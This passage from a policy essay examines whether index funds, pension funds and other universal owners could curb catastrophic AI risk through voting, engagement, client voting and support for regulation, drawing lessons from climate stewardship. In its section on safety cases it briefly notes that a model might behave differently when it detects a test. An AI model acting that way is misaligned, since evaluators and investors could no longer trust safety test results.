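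Shareholders who want higher returns from AI could make an AI race worse. In a proposal submitted for Amazon's 2027 meeting, SOC Investment Group asks how much future revenue Amazon needs for its AI investments to match the company's returns over the past ten years. The group points out that Amazon's free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) was minus $42 billion over the latest twelve months. Amazon also has $267 billion of commitments that do not appear on its balance sheet.

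These are sensible questions for an investor. But if Amazon responds by trying to earn more from its data centres instead of building fewer, its managers may feel more pressure to release models early.

### Do low votes show a lack of concern?

Fund managers often reply that a vote against an AI proposal is a judgement on the proposal, not on the importance of AI. Glass Lewis largely agrees, and thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible remedy. For example, a shareholder could want better oversight of AI at Alphabet but vote against assigning it to the audit committee, because audit committees already have a lot to do. Similarly, the 0.001% vote for Amazon's advisory council doesn't show that shareholders are indifferent to workers.

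Some proposals also ask shareholders to take a side in a political dispute. The Jewish civil rights group ADL (2025) and its investment affiliate JLens saw the Microsoft proposal on misuse by customers as part of a campaign to boycott Israel, and welcomed its defeat. An investor who shared that view might still support a similar report on criminals who use AI to design weapons.

But bad drafting can't explain the whole record. PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation* reproduces the request on misuse by customers. The request was for a single report, at reasonable cost and without confidential information, and did not specify which customers Microsoft should drop. It is also unlikely that all 142 social proposals on Vanguard's ballots were badly designed, since Northern Trust supported about a third of a similar set. Vanguard either applies a much stricter standard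 or doesn't think voting for such proposals is its job.

Managers' defence that they prefer to influence companies privately is harder to test. A manager who meets Microsoft's directors several times a year may well learn more, and achieve more, than one who votes for a proposal requesting a report. But directors can see how the manager votes. If it has opposed every proposal on a subject, they have less reason to expect consequences for ignoring its private requests.

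Managers could make this defence more convincing by publishing what they ask of AI developers, even if they kept the replies confidential. Pension funds could compare managers if each one listed the developers it had asked about tests for dangerous capabilities and noted which had since changed their practice. They can't compare managers on catastrophic risk from voting records alone, because managers haven't yet had a proposal on it to vote on.

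## Why might fund managers do less than their clients' portfolios warrant?

Fund managers vote shares whose gains and losses belong to their clients. A manager that helped prevent a catastrophe would earn only slightly more in fees, and its rivals' clients would benefit just as much as its own. Managers also run many funds whose interests conflict, and their staff would struggle to judge whether a new AI model is safe. Pension funds that invest for their own members have a stronger incentive, because the members keep the whole gain. Some managers now let clients choose how their shares vote, but few clients have done so, and at Vanguard the most popular option is to vote with company boards.

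### What a manager gains from a safer market

In the earlier example, an economic collapse would cost listed companies $30 trillion, so cancelling a release that adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability of a collapse saves them an expected $30 billion. If a fund manager's clients own 7% of every listed company and the manager persuades a developer to cancel such a release, the clients save an expected $2.1 billion. The manager charges them 0.1% of their assets each year, so it gains an expected $2.1 million a year in fees.

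*Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) compares what clients and fund managers gain from stewardship, meaning investors' use of votes, meetings and public pressure to influence companies. Suppose stewardship costs C and raises the value of the clients' shares by ΔV, and the manager's fee is a fraction f of the shares' value. Clients want the work done if C is less than ΔV, but the manager profits only if C is less than fΔV. In one of the paper's examples, stewardship would raise the value of a $1 billion holding by 0.1%. That gain justifies spending up to $1 million, but a manager charging 0.5% would lose money by spending more than $5,000. Actual fees are even lower. In 2017 they averaged 0.25% at BlackRock, 0.16% at State Street and 0.10% at Vanguard, including expenses.

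The condition slightly understates the manager's incentive if f is a single year's fee, because the manager collects fees every year. If the clients stay for twenty years and their savings grow at the manager's discount rate, the extra fees in the AI example are worth $42 million today, which is still only 2% of what the clients gain.

The example also assumes that the manager is certain to succeed. If a campaign has a 3% chance of success, the clients gain an expected $63 million and should be willing to pay $20 million for it, but the manager gains an expected $63,000 a year, barely enough to pay for one analyst.

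If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, $2.1 million would pay for seven. That would be a serious team for the handful of frontier developers, but stewardship departments have to cover thousands of companies. Bebchuk and Hirst found that the Big Three spent a negligible part of their fee income on stewardship and could give most companies only cursory attention. Managers could afford to spend more. One that charges 0.1% on $5 trillion collects $5 billion a year, and a $20 million campaign would use 0.4% of that.

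*Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs* (Kahan and Rock, 2022) is more optimistic about fees. It argues that the largest managers hold so much that even a small increase in fee income gives them a meaningful reason to curb the harm companies do to each other. This is plausible for the $2.1 million fee increase, but not for the $63,000 one.

### Why averting a loss wins no clients

Bebchuk and Hirst conclude that competing with other index funds for clients gives a manager "precisely zero additional incentive" to invest in stewardship. Suppose BlackRock spends $20 million on a campaign that prevents a 10% fall in the market. Vanguard's and State Street's clients avoid the same fall without paying anything. BlackRock's S&P 500 fund does no better than theirs, so nobody has a reason to switch. Clients wouldn't notice the success either, because the fall never happened. If BlackRock does nothing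 and the market falls 10%, its fund will still have tracked the index as intended.

Bebchuk and Hirst add that a manager can't raise its fees to recover the cost, because its returns after fees would then trail its rivals'. This concern seems overstated for AI. Spread over $5 trillion of assets, a $20 million campaign would cost a saver with $100,000 about 40 cents. Few clients would leave over that, though the campaign wouldn't attract many new ones.

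Other scholars have argued that index funds also compete with stock-picking funds, and so have a reason to improve the companies they hold. Bebchuk and Hirst reply that some stock-picking funds will beat the index however well its companies perform. The argument from competition is even weaker for a market-wide catastrophe, since averting it also helps the stock-picking funds' clients.

Managers who pick shares have a similar problem. If they campaign for change at a company, they pay the whole cost but share the gain with every other shareholder. Gordon's *Systematic Stewardship* (2022) calls the result "rational reticence", meaning that managers rarely make their own proposals and instead judge those that activist hedge funds and others put forward. The Big Three submitted no shareholder proposals in the decade that Bebchuk and Hirst studied. This reticence helps explain why shareholders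 have had no known vote on catastrophic AI risk.

A manager that confronts a company can also lose business. Workplace retirement plans supplied 14% to 20% of each Big Three manager's American client assets in 2017, and employers influence which funds these plans offer. Suppose the employees of a large technology company hold $20 billion in a manager's funds at a fee of 0.1%. The manager earns $20 million a year from them, almost ten times its gain from averting the $30 billion loss. Bebchuk and Hirst cite a study by Cvijanović, Dasgupta and Zachariadis, which found that managers with large business ties to a company were more likely to support its executives in close votes. The Big Three separate their stewardship staff from their sales staff to prevent such favouritism. Bebchuk and Hirst worry more that managers adopt voting policies lenient towards every company, which this separation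 would not prevent.

Political backlash may be an especially strong deterrent. Even if the Big Three knew tougher stewardship would raise the value of their portfolios by 5%, they might hold back because executives would lobby for laws to limit the fund managers' power. This fear seems reasonable given the lawsuit that Texas and other states brought over coal. AI developers could probably find political allies too, especially if they argued that a delay would help China.

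These incentives do not fully determine what managers do. Bebchuk and Hirst often met people at index funds who seemed to want to do the right thing. Those people would also live through an AI catastrophe or die in it, which matters to them much more than the firm's fee income.

### One manager, many funds

A large manager runs dozens or hundreds of funds, not just the single broad portfolio assumed so far, and a measure that helps one fund can harm another. Exxon and Chevron made up about 42% of BlackRock's American energy fund when Kahan and Rock were writing. If both companies' shares fell by 20%, as in Condon's climate example, investors in that fund would lose about 8%.

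A specialized fund can lose more than a much larger fund gains. When Tallarita simulated a cut in emissions, State Street's S&P 500 fund gained $2.6 billion, while its energy fund, one-sixteenth the size, lost $4.2 billion.

Technology funds create the same conflict over AI. Suppose a safety measure costs AI companies 2% of their value but lowers by 3 percentage points the chance of a crash that would halve all share prices. The lower risk is worth 1.5% of any fund's value. A fund that holds only AI companies would therefore lose on balance, even though a client with a diversified portfolio could gain.

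| | Broad fund | Technology fund |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| Portion in AI companies | 50% | 90% |
| Loss from the cost to AI companies | 1% | 1.8% |
| Gain from the lower risk of a crash | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Net result | Gain of $5 billion | Loss of $300 million |

If a manager's broad fund gains $5 billion and its technology fund loses $300 million, the clients together gain $4.7 billion. The manager may still lose fee income, because specialized funds usually charge more. If the broad fund charges 0.03% and the technology fund charges 0.6%, the manager collects $1.5 million more from the broad fund and $1.8 million less from the technology fund.

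Tallarita explains that a manager must run each mutual fund for that fund's own investors, so it may not sacrifice their interests for investors in another fund. In this example, it should vote the broad fund's shares for the measure and the technology fund's shares against it. In practice, managers usually decide centrally how all their funds will vote. Condon thinks they can keep doing this with little legal risk, since the SEC had brought only one case over conflicted voting, in 2009. Tallarita expects more trouble from clients, who can easily leave a fund if its manager openly works against the fund's interests.

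Splitting the vote between the funds would do little harm to the broad fund's investors. In the example, the broad fund holds $500 billion of AI shares and the technology fund holds $90 billion, so 85% of the manager's votes would still support the measure. Private meetings are harder to split, because a stewardship team can't credibly urge a developer to slow down on behalf of one fund and speed up on behalf of another.

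Trustees of private American pensions have a simpler duty, which is to serve their beneficiaries alone. Kahan and Rock note that even mixed motives breach this rule. Some trusts use a looser rule that only requires the trustee to act in the beneficiaries' best interest, but it doesn't allow a trustee to sacrifice their interests for outsiders either. A trustee whose beneficiaries own the whole market can ask an AI developer for restraint under either rule, because the beneficiaries benefit.

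### Gordon's case for systematic stewardship

Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, argues that index fund managers should mostly ignore the performance of individual companies and try to reduce systematic risk. When one company improves, it often takes business from another company in the same fund, so the investors gain little. Index managers are also poorly equipped to advise a single company because they buy its shares without researching it, which Gordon calls "structural ignorance". But a financial crisis hurts every diversified client. Preventing one also protects workers and consumers, so Gordon thinks this kind of stewardship avoids the main objection to common ownership, that investors profit at customers' expense.

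Much of what Gordon proposes is fairly modest. For example, Gordon wants index managers to consider the danger to the rest of their portfolios before they support a hedge fund that urges a large bank to take more risk. The equivalent in AI would be a hedge fund that wants a developer to cut safety testing to raise profits. Index managers could vote against the hedge fund's board candidates without writing a proposal or running a campaign. They would also face less conflict between funds, because a severe enough crash would hurt the technology fund as well.

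Gordon also points out that a manager's costs are relatively fixed, so its profits fall sharply when its clients' assets shrink. If the market lost the $30 trillion, a manager whose clients held 7% of the market and paid a 0.1% fee would lose $2.1 billion a year. If it had $5 billion of revenue and $3 billion of fixed costs, this would wipe out its profit. That would alarm the manager's owners, but a 0.1-point chance of losing $2.1 billion a year is still an expected loss of $2.1 million a year, as in the original calculation. The manager would lose more if frightened clients also withdrew their money. Withdrawals of a fifth of the remaining assets would reduce its fees by almost another $600 million a year.

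Fisch (2020) raises a different problem. Investors already earn higher expected returns for bearing systematic risk, so reducing the risk may also reduce the returns. The share in the earlier pricing example was worth $100 when investors required a return of 7%. If the world becomes safer and they accept 6.8%, the price rises to about $105. Someone who already owns the share gains 5%, while a young saver who has yet to buy it pays more and can expect a lower return, though with less risk. So when systematic stewardship reduces the risk of a disaster that clients would survive, it helps all diversified clients, but not equally. Extinction is an exception, because investors don't earn a higher expected return for bearing that risk.

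Kahan and Rock object that directors owe a duty to their own company, so a campaign that openly sacrifices one company for the rest of a portfolio invites lawsuits. Gordon's reply, also called *Systematic Stewardship* (2023), argues that large investors already impose such sacrifices. For example, they press companies across the market to put every director up for election each year, although some companies would probably do better with longer terms. Gordon adds that a board could reasonably restrain its own company to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin the company too.

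Gordon thinks the important question is whether shareholders will support such a board, and concedes that people with a lot of money in the stock market may care mostly about its immediate returns. This is a serious problem in the case of AI, because AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500.

### Would intervention leave clients better off?

Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, doubts that diversified investors should want their index managers to intervene at all. Rose accepts that these investors want the most valuable portfolio, but questions whether stewardship is a good way to get it. Stewardship must produce more than it costs and add to what investors could achieve by other means, such as lobbying for new laws.

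Rose identifies four obstacles. Company executives may not do what investors ask, and fund managers may not ask for what their clients need. Investors also have imperfect information, and markets change in response to what companies do.

Even if executives and fund managers behave perfectly, the other two obstacles can make a seemingly worthwhile intervention cost more than it saves. Suppose a delay would cost a developer and its customers $10 billion and seems to save other companies an expected $30 billion. If there is only a 60% chance that the delay reduces the risk at all, the expected saving falls to $18 billion. If rivals then release similar models and undo half of the benefit, the saving falls to $9 billion, which is less than the delay costs.

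Rose concludes that financially motivated investors would generally oppose attempts by index managers to dictate what companies do, but might support demands for disclosure. Disclosure would help mainly by informing others, such as customers, regulators and campaigners. Demanding disclosure makes sense for AI. If publishing safety test results costs a developer $10 million, it is worthwhile even with only a small chance of preventing a $30 billion loss. Rose's argument is less persuasive against simple requests that cost a company little, such as letting outside experts test a model before its release. Kahan and Rock observe that when a request costs the company nothing, investors only need to know that it reduces harm, not by how much.

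### Who could judge a safety case?

For more demanding requests, an investor has to evaluate the developer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The investor must judge whether the testers found everything the model can do, whether it might behave differently when it detects a test, and whether its safeguards would survive a determined attack. Experts disagree about such questions even when they have full access to the model.

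Stewardship teams mostly don't do the kind of work needed to judge whether an AI model is dangerous. Bebchuk and Hirst found that the Big Three's voting guidelines relied on simple facts about a company's governance, such as whether it departs from standard good practice. A team can check such facts at thousands of companies, but a developer could meet every governance standard and still release a dangerous model. Managers could hire specialists, but a developer may refuse to show them confidential evidence. A manager that did receive confidential, price-sensitive information might have to stop its other funds from trading the developer's shares.

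Many investors would find it more practical to pay jointly for one independent evaluator and use its findings. If fifty funds split a $10 million annual budget equally, each would pay $200,000 a year. Friedman's proposed compact, with its safety audits and shared data, would work similarly. Such arrangements would reduce the cost of expertise, but a fund that refused to pay would still benefit if the others reduced the risk.

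Managers who can't judge a proposal might not vote on it. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), Brian Daly, who runs the SEC's investment management division, encouraged managers to reconsider the custom of voting every share on every question. He blames this custom for giving advisory firms too much influence over companies. Not voting might help AI proposals, since most large managers now vote against them. The 2025 proposal on customers' misuse of Microsoft's AI received 26% support. If the Big Three opposed it, support would have been about 35% without their votes.

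### Owners who charge no fee

Averting the expected $30 billion loss would save $120 million for a pension fund that owns 0.4% of every listed company, all of it belonging to the fund's members. A campaign with a 3% chance of success is therefore worth $3.6 million to them. The manager with 7% of the market would gain only about $1.3 million from the same campaign, even counting twenty years of extra fees. The pension fund has nearly three times as much financial reason to act, though it owns less than a seventeenth as many shares.

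Pension funds depend on employees, whose pay may not rise when they prevent a disaster, and each fund can leave the work to others. American public pension funds also face political pressure. Rissman reports that the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state laws, has written a bill under which risks that are mainly "systemic, general, or not investment-specific" would not count as material to an investment. A pension trustee in a state that passed the bill might struggle to justify any work on preventing AI catastrophe.

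Large asset owners can also change their managers' incentives by choosing managers partly for their stewardship. In 2025 Brad Lander, then New York City's comptroller, recommended letting other managers bid for $43 billion that BlackRock was managing. Even at a fee of 0.02%, losing that business would cost BlackRock $8.6 million a year, four times the manager's gain in the AI example. But Rissman notes that while some clients have dismissed managers for neglecting companies' harm to the wider economy, others have dismissed them for paying too much attention to it.

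### Letting clients vote

If managers vote badly on their clients' behalf, an obvious remedy is to let the clients decide. Large investors with separate accounts have long been able to vote their own shares, and managers are now extending the option to people who own part of a shared fund. At Vanguard, participation rose from 82,000 investors in 2025 to 507,000 in 2026, and the assets involved from $9 billion to $151 billion (Vanguard, 2026). Those assets are less than 4% of the roughly $4 trillion eligible. Vanguard plans to include all its American share index funds in 2027.

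Investors choose a general voting policy rather than voting on each proposal. The table shows their choices, weighted by the size of their investments.

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Follow the fund's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones policy focused on wealth | Not offered | Not offered | 23% | 22% |
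| Glass Lewis policy on environmental, social and governance issues | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Not voting (to 2024) or mirror voting (from 2025) | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

The Glass Lewis policy is probably the most likely of these to support proposals on AI safety. Its share has fallen steadily, but the scheme has grown, so the money voted under it rose from about $1.6 billion in 2025 to $18 billion in 2026. If Vanguard held 8% of a developer, all in eligible funds, the policy would still control less than 0.04% of the developer's votes.

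Client voting is unlikely to reduce support for AI proposals much at Vanguard, which already opposes nearly all social proposals. It could have a larger effect at a manager that supports some of them. Younger investors may shift the results over time, since 38% of those under 30 chose the Glass Lewis policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80. But older people own most of the shares, and they have less reason to worry about a catastrophe several decades away.

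Bebchuk and Hirst think it would be counterproductive for index fund investors to decide their funds' votes. Rissman explains that a manager that hands over its votes has less reason to monitor companies or meet their directors. Individual savers also lack a large manager's staff and access to executives. A board may find thousands of small investors easier to ignore than one investor with 8% of the votes. A big pension fund with clear views on AI can benefit from voting its own shares, but most savers will probably have less influence than an attentive manager would have on their behalf.

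Opt-in stewardship might preserve more of that influence. Clients who want more pressure on companies join a separate programme, and a specialized team votes and negotiates for all of them. This also reduces the conflict between funds, since the team works only for clients who have chosen its approach. BlackRock and State Street offer such programmes to selected clients on subjects including climate change and human rights, but Rissman doesn't mention one for AI.

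Both firms hold back at American companies because of the SEC staff's 2025 guidance on passive investors. A smaller manager that owns less than 5% of each developer could press much harder, though it would need many pension funds to join before its votes mattered.

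## What does climate stewardship show, and could owners do more by backing regulation?

Large investors have tested universal ownership theory mainly on climate change, with modest results. They won many long-term promises from oil companies, utilities and other heavy emitters, but the evidence that they lowered emissions is mixed, and many American managers have since withdrawn from the effort. The same methods would probably achieve less with AI, because nobody can measure the risk and the companies that investors would need to restrain make up about half of the S&P 500. Binding rules could restrain the private and founder-controlled developers that shareholders can't. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and some smaller investors have called for rules on AI, though mostly to protect human rights rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

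### What Climate Action 100+ won

Climate Action 100+ is a coalition of investors that presses about 170 of the world's largest emitters to cut greenhouse gases. It began in December 2017 with 225 members managing $26 trillion. By 2023 it had more than 700 members with $68 trillion, although the total may count some money twice, because a pension fund and its asset manager can both belong. *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) calculates that the members together held an average of 4% of each target company's shares in 2017 and 19.5% in 2023.

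Climate Action 100+'s *Progress Update 2025* (2026) reports that 80% of the target companies have set a long-term emissions target and 91% have disclosed that their board oversees climate risk. It also reports large gaps in companies' spending plans and short- and medium-term targets.

These figures can't show what the coalition achieved, because governments, courts and customers were also pressing the same companies. Hastreiter therefore compared the target companies with other large emitters in the same industries, before and after the coalition began its work. The coalition chose its first 100 targets mechanically from a ranking of the largest emitters, so it could not favour companies that already planned to improve. In 2018 it added 61 more without disclosing how it chose them.

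Hastreiter found no statistically significant effect on climate disclosure or on emissions per unit of output. Companies did set more ambitious medium- and long-term targets, but their short-term targets did not change. The more ambitious targets came mainly from the 61 companies added later, which investors may have chosen because those companies were ready to set targets anyway. Hastreiter works for a research centre that supplies the coalition with data, so any bias would more likely favour the coalition.

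The coalition's effect was also no larger at companies where its members owned more shares. This counts against Friedman's proposed compact of asset owners, which relies on size. One possible reason is that the members did not vote their combined 19.5% of the shares as a bloc. Climate Action 100+ tells its members to decide independently how to vote, and not to exchange competitively sensitive information, even with each other. That is sensible legal advice, but it means a company faces hundreds of separate investors.

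Long-term targets are also easy to adopt. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) found little evidence that companies made large or immediate emission cuts after pledging to reach net zero by mid-century.

Kevin Chuah and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2025, finding that the target companies lowered their carbon intensity, particularly in countries with more climate laws. Hastreiter objects that they measured emissions against financial figures such as revenue. If the oil price doubles, an oil company's emissions per dollar of revenue can halve even if its emissions don't change. The Investor Group on Climate Change, one of the networks that run the coalition, concludes from Chuah's work that engagement and regulation complement each other. If pressure from investors works mainly where the law is already strict, investors may be helping to enforce public policy rather than making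 up for its absence.

### Exxon after the board contest

The high point of climate stewardship came in May 2021, when the hedge fund Engine No. 1, which held about $35 million of Exxon shares, won three of the company's twelve board seats. NS Energy reported that CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, supported the challengers, as did New York State's pension fund. That season, DuPont shareholders cast 81% of their votes against management on plastic pollution, and ConocoPhillips lost a vote on stricter emission targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exxon CEO is dealt a stinging setback at hands of activist* (2021).

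The campaign relied heavily on arguments about Exxon's own value. NYU Stern's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021) lists among the grievances ten years of poor returns and the company's refusal to let shareholders meet its independent directors. According to the public relations site Everything-PR, the Big Three treated the contest as a question of competence and capital spending, which let them vote against management without taking a position on climate policy. An investor who owned only Exxon could have voted the same way for the same reasons.

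In May 2024 Exxon completed its $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, which the three new directors supported. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024) reports that Exxon's output in the Permian Basin, the large oilfield under Texas and New Mexico, had risen from 500,000 barrels a day at the time of the contest to 1.3 million, and was expected to reach 2 million in 2027. Much of the rise so far came from wells that Pioneer already operated, so the amount of oil reaching the market rose by less than Exxon's output did.

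The contest may still have led Exxon to plan more low-carbon spending. Before it, Exxon planned to spend $3 billion over five years on hydrogen and carbon capture. Semafor's *Exxon plans to cut low-carbon spending by a third* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company cut its planned low-carbon spending by a third, to $20 billion. The two plans may cover different technologies and periods, but the increase is large. Exxon blamed the cut on weak demand and less supportive government policy, and subsidies probably also explain part of the earlier increase.

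Exxon also expects to meet its 2030 goals for emissions intensity four years early, according to S&P Global, while raising output to 5.5 million barrels a day by 2030. An intensity goal limits emissions per barrel. If emissions per barrel fall by 20% and output rises by 30%, total emissions rise by 4%. An AI developer could similarly satisfy its shareholders by making each model a little safer for its level of ability while releasing far more capable ones.

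### Do companies emit less when the Big Three own more?

Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues (2020), in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, tested whether a company's emissions fell in the year after the Big Three's combined stake in it rose. They studied thousands of companies in 24 developed countries between 2005 and 2018, controlling for each company's size, profits and debts and for the general trend in emissions. Among large companies, an increase of about two percentage points in the stake was associated with emissions about 2% lower. Smaller companies showed no clear pattern.

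Several details suggest pressure from the managers was responsible. The link appeared only where the Big Three held more than 3% or 4% of a company. It was stronger at companies they were likely to contact, and it strengthened as they made firmer public commitments on climate. BlackRock and State Street accounted for most of it. Vanguard, the slowest to make such commitments, showed no clear effect in the main test.

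Something else could both raise the Big Three's stake in a company and lower its emissions. For example, a company that sells its coal plants may become more valuable and enter an index. To get around this problem, Ormazabal and colleagues used the boundary between two American indexes. The Russell 1000 holds the thousand largest companies, and the Russell 2000 holds the next two thousand. Index funds buy more of the company ranked 1,001st than of the one ranked 1,000th, because it is among the largest in its index rather than among the smallest. For companies near the boundary, chance largely determines which index they join. Those that landed in the Russell 2000 had a Big Three stake almost one percentage point higher, and the results imply that each extra point lowered emissions by roughly 5% to 7%.

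This is at least five times the effect per point that the 2% estimate implies. It also concerns medium-sized companies, although the main analysis found an effect only among large ones. Ormazabal and colleagues suggest that smaller companies are less able to risk upsetting a big investor, and accept that estimation error may explain part of the gap. They write that their evidence is not enough to show a causal effect.

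A 2% cut would be useful but small. It would happen once, after a rise in ownership, whereas one estimate is that world emissions need to fall by about 5% every year to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. A company can also lower its own emissions by selling a power plant to a private buyer that keeps it running, which doesn't help a universal owner's other holdings because the plant still emits.

### The American retreat

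IPE counted 71 departures from Climate Action 100+ after June 2023. Of these, 45 were voluntary withdrawals, mostly by American investors, and the rest were administrative changes such as mergers. The asset management arms of J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs left, as did State Street. ISS-Corporate's *Climate Action 100+* (2026) notes that BlackRock moved its membership to an affiliate outside the United States.

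Politics was a large part of the reason. Republicans in Congress accused the coalition of acting as a "climate cartel", and Texas and other states brought their antitrust suit over coal. The Dutch campaign group Follow This also attributes BlackRock's and Vanguard's exits from a separate net-zero group to that suit, though Vanguard left in 2022, two years before the states sued. In 2024 Exxon sued Follow This and the investment firm Arjuna Capital to keep their climate proposal off its ballot, and neither submitted an environmental proposal the following year. The voting adviser ISS supported no environmental proposals in 2025.

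Support in shareholder votes has also weakened, though unevenly. At Shell in May 2026, a climate resolution from Follow This received 13% of the vote, less than the group's proposals in earlier years, at a meeting dominated by the oil crisis that followed the Iran war. But at BP, more than half of the votes opposed management proposals that threatened climate reporting and in-person meetings, according to Corporate Knights' *Shareholder activists are changing tactics for promoting sustainability*. Investors may be more willing to defend existing disclosures and rights than to ask for new ones.

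More than 600 investors remain in Climate Action 100+, and its leadership looks international. The six committee members quoted in its latest progress report work for Fidelity International and for investors based in Britain, Canada, Australia and Mexico. This matters for AI because most frontier developers are American, and American managers cast the largest blocks of shareholder votes at these companies. A European fund still willing to press Microsoft usually owns 1% of it or less.

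Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group, spent five years pressing companies to honour their voluntary climate commitments. In June 2026 it said, "We've come to the conclusion that the results are limited," and called on financial regulators to step in, according to paNOW's *Climate advocacy group calls out financial watchdogs on 'voluntary approach' failures* (2026). Carbon Pulse's *Canadian climate investor advocacy group closes down* reports that the group is closing because it does not think accountability to investors is enough.

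*Does investor pressure matter?*, by the think tank Carbon Tracker, accepts that climate resolutions rarely passed, but argues that critics overlook how investors changed oil companies' spending, which determines how much oil is extracted. This is plausible, since investors who had lost money on large projects had good reason to ask for dividends instead. But on this account, shareholders were protecting the value of oil companies, and the benefit to the climate was incidental. Investors could slow AI in a similar way if data centres turn out to be bad investments.

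### How AI differs from carbon

The climate coalition used emissions to choose which companies to press and to check whether they had improved. AI risk has no comparable measure, and experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A developer can therefore answer any request by saying that its models are already safe enough, and an investor will find it hard to prove otherwise. Even though emissions could be measured well, companies mostly agreed to distant targets rather than immediate cuts. The equivalent in AI would be a promise to pause at a level of capability that no current model has reached.

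Climate damage also builds up gradually. If an oil company misses its target this year, some of the harm has been done, but its owners can vote against the directors next year and still prevent the rest. After an AI catastrophe, owners might not get another chance to vote. Smaller accidents may come first, and one could push shareholders to act, as ten years of poor returns did at Exxon, but nobody can count on an accident that is serious enough to do that without being catastrophic.

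Partial success also helps less with AI than with climate. Each tonne of carbon that a company avoids emitting reduces the damage, unless another company emits it instead, but one AI developer's restraint may achieve almost nothing if a rival soon releases a similar model.

Restraint also costs an index fund far more in AI than in oil and gas. Suppose oil and gas companies make up 4% of an index and AI companies 49%. A measure that cuts the value of the oil and gas companies by 10% costs the fund 0.4%, while one that does the same to the AI companies costs it 4.9%. It also helped Exxon's challengers that its shares had lagged those of its peers for years. A fund manager has a harder time justifying to clients a vote against the board of a company that has produced much of the index's recent gains.

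Investors have a stronger financial reason to care about AI than about climate change, because a loss in ten years matters more to them than a loss in 2100. But they may have less time to act. Climate Action 100+ took six years to gather members who held a fifth of its target companies' shares, and shareholders vote only once a year. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

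Investors would have to deal with fewer than a dozen frontier AI developers, compared with about 170 companies in 15 sectors for climate. That would make expertise easier to share, but it would not help much with developers whose founders control the votes.

### What binding rules could do that votes cannot

A law applies to developers regardless of who owns them. OpenAI, Meta and xAI would have to follow the same safety rule as Microsoft, even though Microsoft is the only one of the four where outside shareholders can outvote management. A law also removes the fear of falling behind. In the earlier race between two developers, each gained $40 billion by going fast, whatever the other did. If going fast also carried an expected penalty of more than $40 billion, both would go safe, even if they had no shareholders in common.

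Few existing penalties are close to that size. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models, which would be $12 billion for a company with revenue of $400 billion. A regulator with the power to block releases would not need to set the right fine, but it would need to know which releases to block. Regulators also have limited reach abroad. The EU can set conditions for any model sold in Europe, but neither it nor California can restrain a Chinese developer that sells only in China.

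Regulation does more to overcome shareholders' limited power than their limited motive. A strict licensing law that lowered the value of AI companies would raise the same conflict as the industry-wide slowdown discussed earlier. An owner who counts only shares would support the law only if it removed about fifty times as much extinction risk as Americans who count their own lives would require. A universal owner could therefore have a financial reason to lobby against a law that would be very good for the public.

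The conflict almost disappears for cheaper rules. Incident reports and outside audits cost developers little, so an owner has reason to back them even if it expects only a tiny reduction in risk. A rule that stops a wasteful race could raise the developers' combined profits, from $80 billion to $100 billion in the earlier example.

Owners would still be tempted to let others do the work of backing regulation, since a good law protects every portfolio. But one law covers all developers, and investors can share the cost of supporting it. By contrast, in the contest over a few seats on Exxon's board, the company alone spent tens of millions of dollars, according to Fox Business's *Exxon loses board seats to activist hedge fund in landmark climate vote*.

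### What investors have asked of AI lawmakers

The clearest statement on AI regulation from a universal owner comes from Norway's sovereign wealth fund. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho write that the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, expects to benefit from comprehensive regulation of AI as a "long-term, diversified financial investor". They want clear safety standards and certainty about who is liable for harm, and describe an international oversight body as an option that many experts and companies favour. Reuters reported in 2023 that Nicolai Tangen, the fund's chief executive, had called on governments to regulate AI faster. This is close to what the theory predicts, but it is general support for regulation and doesn't commit the fund to any particular bill.

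Other investors did lobby on a particular law. In February 2023, 149 of them signed the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Investor Statement in Support of Digital Rights Regulations* (2023), which asked the EU to strengthen its draft AI Act. Together they managed or advised on $1.66 trillion. Most were Swiss pension funds and foundations, including the pension funds of the Swiss National Bank and the physics laboratory CERN. Larger managers such as Aviva Investors, Robeco and Storebrand also signed, but none of the Big Three did.

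In their letter, the investors asked for human rights assessments at every stage of an AI system's life, a public register of who uses high-risk AI, a right to compensation or other remedy, and bans on predictive policing and on facial recognition in public places. They did not mention loss of control or models that could help someone build a weapon, though the EU did not add its duties for models with "systemic risk" until later that year. The final Act contains narrower versions of some of the bans the investors wanted, but many human rights groups had asked for the same bans, so it is impossible to separate the letter's influence from theirs.

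Large investors can do more than this when they care about a rule. In IIGCC, Eurosif and PRI's *Investor joint statement on Omnibus Legislation* (2025), 162 investors asked the EU not to weaken its sustainability rules, including those that require companies to report on their environmental effects. These investors had about €6.6 trillion in assets, roughly four times as much as those behind the AI letter.

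EFAMA, the trade association for European fund managers, has since supported amendments to lighten the AI Act. EFAMA's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) argues that they would reduce paperwork and preserve the law's main aims. In May 2026, negotiators agreed a text that, according to Amnesty International's *EU*, weakens the Act. EFAMA's statement does not discuss frontier models. But fund managers use AI in their own businesses and pay to comply with the Act, while most of the benefit of a safer market goes to their clients.

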